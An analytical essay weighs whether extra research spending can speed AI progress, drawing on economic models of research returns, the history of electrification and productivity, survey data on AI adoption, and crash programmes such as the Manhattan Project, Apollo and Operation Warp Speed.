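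Labour's share was probably much higher in the decades that Douglas and Verstyuk studied, when a researcher with a desktop computer could do useful work. For today's frontier developers, the lower estimates are more credible. But the 0.14 figure is probably too low for a developer that spends most of its extra money on chips, since it applies to money spent on researchers. If staff and compute both rise tenfold, a λ of 0.4 multiplies the pace by 2.5.

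### How fast research has to grow

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for three areas of AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers and progress by algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 90% intervals are wide. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38.

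These values suggest that ideas in AI have been getting harder to find fairly slowly, but they are little help in predicting what extra researchers would achieve. Averaged over the three areas, the estimated exponents are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ten times the researchers would work 25 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. Their data contain only an average rate of progress for each area, which can give a rough value for the ratio r = λ/β but not for λ and β separately. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.29 would give the same r, but ten times the researchers would then work only 2.5 times as fast.

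The estimates of r may also be too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from larger machines, as with the transformer.

Ho and Whitfill allow for this by considering the case where research labour grows but compute doesn't. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, growing labour alone has only a third of the effect of growing both. Their estimates then fall by a factor of three, to between 0.4 and 0.6, well below 1.

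They also collected figures on OpenAI since late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×, while algorithmic efficiency in language models improved about 3× a year. If compute gets a weight of two thirds and staff one third, OpenAI's research input grew about 3.2× a year. That makes r about 0.96, even when compute grows along with staff.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and computing power have grown more slowly, so its figures probably overstate growth in the whole research effort. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training. For other fields, Forethought cites central values of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning and scheduling) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The evidence doesn't settle whether r for language models is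 above or below 1.

### Why time resists money

Real projects have steps that depend on one another, which limits how many people can usefully work at once. The Jones model has no such limit, so in the model enough researchers could finish any project in an afternoon. Frederic Scherer, an economist who studied American weapons programmes, explained in the 1960s why finishing sooner costs disproportionately more. A hurried team starts later steps before it knows the results of earlier ones, so it has to redo some of the work. It also pays for several approaches at once, because it can't wait to see whether the first one fails.

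Suppose that each approach to a problem takes a year, costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of working. A team that tries one at a time needs 3.3 years and $3.3 million on average. Trying five at a time cuts the average to 1.2 years and raises the cost to $6 million. Trying ten at a time costs another $4.3 million and saves only two more months, and no budget can bring the time below a year.

Edwin Mansfield and colleagues later asked managers at industrial firms what particular innovations would have cost on a shorter schedule. The answers showed the same pattern, with costs rising more and more steeply as the schedule shortened, but they were only estimates because the managers had run each project just once.

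The problem is worse in software. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who are already behind, and coordination gets harder as the number of pairs of people rises from 45 in a team of 10 to 1,225 in a team of 50. Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and it applies best to tasks that can't be divided cleanly. An AI developer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving newcomers separate experiments, if it has the chips to run them.

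Money can also disappear into pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that increases in American government research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers significantly. Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train more scientists. Goolsbee calculated that economists who ignored this would overestimate the effect of research spending by 30–50%. (The doubling of the National Institutes of Health's budget around 2000 raises the same question.)

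The contest for AI researchers since 2025 looks similar. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. Such offers may speed up the company that makes them, but they mostly move researchers from one developer to another. The field as a whole has to wait for new people to learn the work, so an estimate based on one company's experience will overstate how much the same proportional increase in spending would speed up the whole field.

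Training runs also limit speed, because they can take three months or more. If a developer needs a year to produce a new model, including three months for the main training run, doing everything else ten times as fast would cut the total to 3.9 months, and doing it instantly would still leave three. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this limit: improving an existing model through post-training, and finding methods that need less training. OpenAI took something like the first approach with GPT-5, but nobody knows how far either can go.

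Expanding the supply of chips takes longer. *GATE* cites a survey of 635 chip plants, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. *GATE* models this difficulty as a cost that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Under its default settings, adding 50% to the stock of computing power in a year costs 3.75 times the ordinary price per unit, and adding 100% costs ten times as much as the ordinary price. Doubling the rate of expansion from 50% to 100% therefore multiplies the total cost by more than five.

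That penalty looks too large for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has more than doubled each year, while chips' performance per dollar has kept improving. Chip makers may have achieved this by diverting capacity from other products, which they can't do indefinitely.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A developer that can't get more chips could hire people to make better use of the ones it has. How well this works depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, or complements, so that the scarcer one limits progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this question in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

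Whether labour and compute appear to be substitutes or complements depends on how compute is measured. They came out as substitutes when compute was measured by the total amount available for research. Measuring it by how many experiments near the size of frontier models a company could run, which allows for the growth of those models, made them strong complements. Four companies over about a decade provide too little data to choose between the two versions.

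The choice depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports University of Chicago research which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer, and with the expensive error in Kaplan's early scaling recipe. But small runs do predict some properties of large ones, which is why scaling laws exist, and researchers may learn to predict more. The evidence favours complements for the biggest changes in method, while many smaller improvements probably need little compute to test.

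Even if labour and compute are complements, adding only one of them can still speed up research somewhat. A forum post with a very similar title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a standard formula in which a parameter ρ (rho) sets how strictly the scarcer input limits the work. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers with today's compute would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, ten times as many researchers would make it 2.8 times as fast. At ρ = −1, a much stricter limit, the same increase would make it 1.8 times as fast, and no number of researchers could more than double the pace.

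Quite different views about compute therefore imply that a budget that multiplies staff by ten would make research roughly two or three times faster. These views differ far more on what millions of AI researchers would achieve.

Critics of the stricter values point out that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without halting AI progress. This objection is good if progress depends on total compute, but weaker if researchers need experiments near frontier size, because those have become more expensive as the supply of compute has grown.

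### Progress has continued because inputs have grown

An obvious objection to the economists' argument is that AI progress has not slowed down. Research inputs have so far grown fast enough to make up for falling returns, as they did for decades in the chip industry. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and argues that research effort is probably growing more slowly. If developers can keep adding people and chips, they may not care much that each addition achieves less than the last.

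The number of researchers still matters. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would slow dramatically with only a tenth as many. Even with a λ of 0.4, the pace would drop to 40% of its present level.

But the reply holds only while inputs keep growing. In the Jones model, the long-run pace depends on how fast research grows, and a one-off increase brings progress forward by a limited amount. If a field's research effort jumps tenfold and then grows at its old rate, the field will never be further ahead than the time its effort would otherwise have taken to grow tenfold. That is two years at the growth rate of OpenAI's inputs, and more than thirty in the chip industry, where research grew by about 7% a year. A sudden increase in funding can therefore bring progress forward by far fewer years in AI, where budgets are already rising fast, than in a slow-growing field.

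The recent rate of growth will be hard to sustain. For example, after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. If staff and compute stayed constant, the Jones model implies that the pace of software progress would halve in about eleven months with Ho and Whitfill's average β of 1.01, or in a little under three years with the 0.32 that *GATE* uses.

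## The case that practice moves only as fast as organisations do

A hospital gains nothing from a better model until it has bought a product built on the model, trained staff to use it and decided who is responsible for its mistakes. Doubling a developer's research budget doesn't speed up any of these steps much. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such steps set the pace of change. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

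Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Some readers came to accept it after GPT-5 disappointed them, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told them they had misunderstood it. Evidence for or against the thesis has to come from what people do with AI models, not from whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough.

### Where the time goes

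Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the stages of change to three. In an example from Jotwell, a new language model is invention, a legal research tool built on it is innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and institutions, and each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

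Turning a model into a reliable product takes time because a model can do well in testing and badly in use. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in 2021 researchers checked it on patients at a Michigan hospital system and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next tool for longer, and its lawyers will want to know who pays when the tool is wrong.

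Individuals then have to learn what the product is good for, which is slow but fairly predictable. Changes that need many parties to agree are much less predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

They add that AI often speeds up a step that wasn't the main cause of delay. Suppose a law firm takes a week to draft a contract and the other side takes three weeks to respond. If AI cuts the drafting to a day, the deal takes 22 days instead of 28. No model can get the firm below 21 days unless the other side also responds faster.

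In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a research idea takes 10–20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, after which big improvements arrive every six months or so. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though copies cost nothing, because some businesses wait to see how others fare and some don't want to change how they work. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969. A free version, Linux, followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer (he cites driverless cars), and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

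Brooks offers examples rather than a count, and one of them, Linux, spread slowly because it had to displace systems that already worked. WhatsApp launched in 2009 and had a billion users by 2016, but people could use it without reorganising a company. Brooks's figure of 20 years is more plausible for software that businesses have to rebuild their work around, which is the kind that matters most for the economy.

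### How factories took forty years to use electricity

The best historical evidence for this view comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990). In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity. David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. A typical factory then had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put machines where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use.

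The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel and little else. Some owners went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. By 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery.

The large gains came from the "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains that, without overhead shafts, factories could be light single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order in which materials moved through them. Engineers understood these advantages well before most owners acted on them. Old plants still worked, so scrapping them made no financial sense, and power was expensive until large utilities lowered the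 price in the 1910s. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new kind of factory.

Electric motors began supplying more than half of factory power around 1920, roughly forty years after the first power station opened. Over the next decade, productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year. David calculated that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth.

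The forty-year lag in electrification had several causes, and only some of them apply to AI. Old buildings and expensive electricity explain part of it. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge. Wages rose after mass immigration to the United States ended, which gave managers a new reason to reorganise. The length of the lag therefore depended on incentives, and forecasters can't treat it as a constant.

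### The productivity J-curve

"The Productivity J-Curve" (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on retraining, new processes and clean data. National accounts record the cost of this work but mostly omit the asset it creates.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It adopts a new technology and assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning the work, so output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has also built something valuable that the measure leaves out. If the redesign then lets all 100 employees make 115 units a year, measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point. That overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the ten person-years of labour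 that nobody counted as investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used stock-market values to estimate how much uncounted capital companies had built up around computers and software. Including that capital raised their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 to about 16% above the official figure.

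The J-curve theory is convenient for anyone who sells AI, because poor results today are as consistent with large gains later as with AI that never delivers them. One way to tell which is more likely is to check whether companies are investing in the reorganisation that the theory says must come before the gains. TechRadar's *'The progress is real'* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which three in five companies had redesigned jobs moderately because of AI, 15% extensively and 1% completely. If those answers are accurate, most companies have adopted AI but largely kept their existing ways of working.

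### Many users, few hours

Consumers have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electricity. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). About 8.5% of these weekly users pay for it.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. In August 2024 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on older government surveys of computer use. About 39% had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after the first IBM PC, and the internet about 20% two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. Stanford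 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population after three years.

The comparison favours AI, because the first IBM PC cost over $1,500 and ChatGPT is free to use on a device that people already own. The same economists estimated that generative AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of American work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor stress figures of this kind under the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

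GPT-5 then introduced an automatic switch that sent hard questions to a reasoning model. Use of these models rose dramatically, as they acknowledge, without users having to learn anything or change a habit. They fairly count this as a success for patient product design, but it is also awkward for their argument, because it means a developer can remove some barriers to diffusion in a single release.

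### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths, mainly because the surveys differ in their questions and in the firms they cover. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a very large sample of businesses about their AI use in the previous two weeks. Its original question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. It rose to 22% over the following eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

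*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found a much higher figure. Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* reports an even higher one from Stanford's AI Index. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its 85,000 business customers pay for AI rather than surveying them.

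| Source | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, 2026 | AI in any business function | 22% |
| Ramp, 2026 | Paying for Anthropic's services | 45% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Qazinform, from the AI Index | Corporate adoption | 88% |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, because the Bureau samples even the smallest businesses. It probably understates the share of the economy that these AI-using firms make up, since large firms adopt sooner. If the figure rises by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five years for most firms to use AI. It could happen sooner, because adoption of a new technology usually speeds up before it levels off, but Understanding AI reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying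 Anthropic has barely grown since July 2026.

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Firms have adopted agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, even less. Agent use was in single digits in nearly every department, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and concluded that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

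### From faster work to more output

Workers who do use AI often get more done. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, those randomly chosen to get a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks than the others.

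Such gains don't always appear. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. AI made them 19% slower. METR's 2026 follow-up pointed to a modest speedup, but the estimate is unreliable because some programmers declined to do tasks without AI.

Even the good results add little to the economy as a whole. Gains of 14–26% on 0.5–3.5% of work hours would raise total output by between 0.07% and 0.9%. Quartz cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that puts AI's contribution to productivity at only 0.01 percentage points. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues find that most of the improvement began too early for generative AI to explain it.

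Some of the gain in workers' productivity also never reaches customers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) compared several stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to review the code, test it and decide that it is worth releasing, and downloads depend on whether users want it.

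But counts of releases and downloads miss software that companies write for themselves. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's American customers, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated work that people used to do by hand. So the figures of 180% and 30% may exaggerate how much effort is wasted, though nobody has measured by how much.

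The researchers also scored almost 300 uses of AI by their value and by how much the organisation had to change. The most valuable uses almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines. Firms that handed out licences and waited tended to get narrow uses of modest value, as we would expect from David's history of the factory. The proportions won't hold for firms in general, because the evidence comes from a company that sells AI and the interviewers picked customers for variety. But the company has little reason to exaggerate how much organisational change its product requires.

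### Profits and the AI100 verdict

Profits have moved even less than output. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. In Deloitte's more encouraging survey, 28% of respondents credited AI with revenue growth, up from 20% earlier in 2026. All of these are managers' own impressions, and few firms can calculate what they would have earned without AI.

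In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years, concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way." *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12-person panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

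AI companies' rapidly growing revenue doesn't refute the panel's findings, because that revenue is their customers' cost. Customers expect a return, but they may be wrong, or it may take longer than they think.

The panel's evidence on jobs is mixed. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had no effect on earnings or hours. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records, and could rule out average effects above about 1%. Their study has the stronger design, but its surveys ended in 2024, before companies had capable agents. Hiring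 is one of the easiest things for an organisation to change, so a drop in junior recruitment could come years before any redesign of the work.

The same panel, however, concluded that AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, as Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. People in these fields can often try a tool on their own, without getting a regulator's approval or rebuilding a supply chain.

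### What happened to radiologists

Medicine is harder to change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Radiology looked like an easy field for AI to change, because the images are digital, hospitals hold millions of them, and many come with a diagnosis. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a group of radiologists. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI devices for radiology, about three quarters of the medical AI devices on its list.

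Radiologists have still prospered. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress* (2025). Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic told the New York Times that year that it employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

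Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the devices look for one condition on one kind of scan, so covering a radiologist's work would take dozens of them. Many also perform worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators cleared nearly all the devices to assist a doctor, who still has to sign the report, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Reading scans takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. When reading gets faster, doctors also tend to order more scans.

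Hinton's mistake was partly technical, because a model that beat radiologists at detecting pneumonia still couldn't read every kind of scan. More general models may remove that limit. They won't change the rules on liability, and it's hard to tell from this case how long those rules would last if a system were plainly better than a doctor. Radiology also has unusually strong legal protection, so it is a poor guide to occupations such as translation, where customers are free to stop paying a person.

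### Software needs no new factories

One objection to the comparison with the electric motor is that a factory owner had to wait for a building to wear out, whereas a company can use a new model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment removes one delay, but expect it to make diffusion only slightly faster.

History suggests that the gain could be larger than that. Steam power raised British productivity most after 1850, about eighty years after James Watt's patent of 1769. Electrification took about forty years, and computers took about twenty-five, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth in the mid-1990s. According to an article on technology and growth in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025), the productivity gains from computing were historically unprecedented in speed and size, and society has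 become better at exploiting new technologies. If the lag keeps shrinking at this rate, AI's large gains would arrive about 15 years after ChatGPT, in the late 2030s. Three cases with loosely chosen starting dates can't support a precise forecast, but they are evidence against assuming another forty-year lag.

AI companies also seem to adopt their own tools almost at once, judging by the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, so organisations are not bound to take decades. This is much weaker evidence about hospitals or banks, because AI companies are young, employ the people who understand the tools best, and do work that a computer can often check. They could still influence slower industries by example, or by competing with them. The American textile mills and car plants that gained most from electricity were often new, and a start-up that organises its work around AI from the beginning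 likewise has no old process to dismantle.

How well a firm is run also seems to affect whether it adopts AI. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, found that British firms with stronger management practices were more likely to adopt AI, but not robots or specialised software. If good management causes the difference, access to better models won't be enough for firms with weaker management, and managers improve slowly.

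A more radical reply is that AI could do the reorganising. Earlier technologies couldn't map a company's workflow, write the software that connects its systems or train its staff. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. This is a good objection to forecasting from today's surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits lie outside the AI system, in law, institutions and the need for other people's consent, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

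Spending within firms already gives some support to the view that practice changes quickly. Customers who were paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later, according to Understanding AI, which cites the company's prospectus. Among users at OpenAI's business customers, the 17% who use its coding agent, Codex, account for 63% of the tokens. A small group has changed how it works very quickly while most of its colleagues have not, so workforce averages will miss the change until it spreads beyond programmers.

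## Whether crash programmes outside AI bought speed

Most estimates of what extra research money achieves come from fields whose budgets grew over decades. Crash programmes test this more directly, because a government multiplies spending within a few years and usually specifies the result it wants. The United States built an atomic bomb and landed people on the Moon this way, and in 2020 it had vaccines against a new disease within a year. In the late 1970s it spent as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo, but got no comparable result.

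In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, Stine (2009) put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five years, Apollo at $98 billion over 14 years, and energy research at $118 billion over 35 years, all in 2008 prices. Apollo and the energy programme of 1975–80 each averaged about $7 billion a year. The table gives her figures for the peak year of each programme, along with figures for two later health programmes.

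| Programme | Known at the start | Peak spending | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Fission, and the theory of a uranium bomb | 0.4% of GDP, 1% of federal spending | 1944, if all went well | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Rocketry, and one 15-minute American spaceflight | 0.4% of GDP, 2.2% of federal spending | End of the 1960s | Landing in July 1969 |
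| Energy research, from 1974 | Varied by technology | 0.1% of GDP, 0.5% of federal spending | Energy self-sufficiency by 1980 | Imports continued for decades |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Which viral protein to target | Under 0.1% of GDP | 300 million doses by January 2021 | First vaccine in December 2020, about 64 million doses by the end of January |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | Varied by project | About 0.2% of GDP (whole budget) | None for results | No clear rise in output |

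Stine gives 1946 as the peak year for the Manhattan Project, which is probably an error. Her percentages for the project's share of federal spending and of GDP imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, which fits 1944 or 1945 but not 1946. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment, about 125,000 people, in June 1944.

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists had done most of the basic science before the money arrived. German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Britain's MAUD Committee reported in 1941 that a large enough mass of purified uranium-235 would fission with fast neutrons, as a bomb requires. In a 1942 letter now in the National Security Archive, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that a controlled release of atomic energy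 was certainly possible. He thought an explosive was very probable, though nobody could be sure until one was built.

The main obstacle was producing enough fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. The alternative was to make plutonium in a reactor. In May 1942 the committee in charge considered three ways of separating uranium, along with the plutonium route. According to Gosling's official history for the Department of Energy, the committee couldn't tell which was most promising and recommended moving all four to pilot plants and full production planning.

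Officials dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, that November and later added another. By 1945 the uranium plants worked in sequence, each further enriching the output of the one before. Running several routes also protected the schedule. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from the big reactors would detonate too early in the simple gun-like design planned for it, so they switched to a harder design that a small group had already begun to study.

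Wellerstein reports that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the production sites at Hanford and Oak Ridge, and 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory. The project still finished late and far over budget. In late 1942, planners had hoped to have enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. Stine cites an original estimate of $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final $2.2 billion. Bush's estimate in December 1942, after the chain reaction had been achieved and the plants chosen, was $400 million according to Wellerstein and $500 million according to Atomic Archive. Both figures are less than a quarter of the final cost.

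Two comparisons suggest that spending on the Manhattan Project saved years, though neither isolates the effect of money. Between 1939 and 1941, a small government committee worked from much of the same physics and, in Wellerstein's account, got little done, but it lacked the later British calculations. Germany never paid for a production programme and was nowhere near a bomb when it surrendered, but it had also driven out many of its best physicists.

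### Apollo

When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, one American had been to space, for 15 minutes. But engineers understood the physics, and work on the rocket's main engine had begun in the 1950s. Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade left some slack, since NASA had thought 1967 possible.

Spending on Apollo peaked at $3 billion in the 1966 financial year, two thirds of NASA's budget. The Saturn V rocket alone took $6.4 billion of the programme's $19.4 billion, by Stine's figures. NASA had different contractors build the rocket stages, the main spacecraft and the lunar lander at the same time. It also shortened testing. Engineers usually flew a new rocket's first stage alone and added the others on later flights, but in 1963 NASA decided to test all three stages together. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts around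 the Moon 13 months later.

Hurrying also did harm. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. NASA still met its deadline five months early.

Apollo shows clearly that money can produce a demonstrated result, but it is weak evidence that money changes practice. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since. The government stopped paying for flights once it had what it wanted, and they were far too expensive for anyone else to continue.

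### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 11 months later. The previous record was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, and build up production only when they have good evidence that a vaccine works. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still running, so that doses of any vaccine that worked would be ready at once. The government would have to throw away the doses of any that failed. The programme backed six vaccines of three types, and three of the six had American authorisation by March 2021.

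Money could shorten the trials too, up to a point. A vaccine trial has to run until enough volunteers have caught the disease, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. Pfizer's plan required 164 cases, and the company enrolled about 44,000 volunteers. But regulators also wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose, and more money could not shorten that period.

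The 11 months rested on decades of earlier research. In 1990 scientists injected mice with messenger RNA, the genetic instructions that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines carry. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter it so that the immune system would tolerate it better. By 2017 researchers working on a related coronavirus had shown how to hold the spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much this research mattered. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but after four decades of well-funded work there still isn't one that protects people. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside cells, and nobody has found a reliable way to train the immune system against it.

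It is hard to say how much of the speed came from Warp Speed itself. Pfizer took no American development money, although it had a $1.95 billion order that depended on authorisation. It finished a week before Moderna, which had about $2.5 billion in development funding and orders. So a rich company with a guaranteed buyer could move just as fast without a research subsidy. The programme probably did more for Moderna, a small firm that had never sold a product, and for the supply of doses.

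Even that supply fell short of the programme's first target of 300 million doses by January 2021, which officials later softened to having the first doses by then. The Government Accountability Office counted about 64 million doses by the end of that month. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then, because states had to set up clinics and decide who went first.

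### Doubling the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Congress then held the budget almost flat. By 2007 it bought about 11% less research than at its peak.

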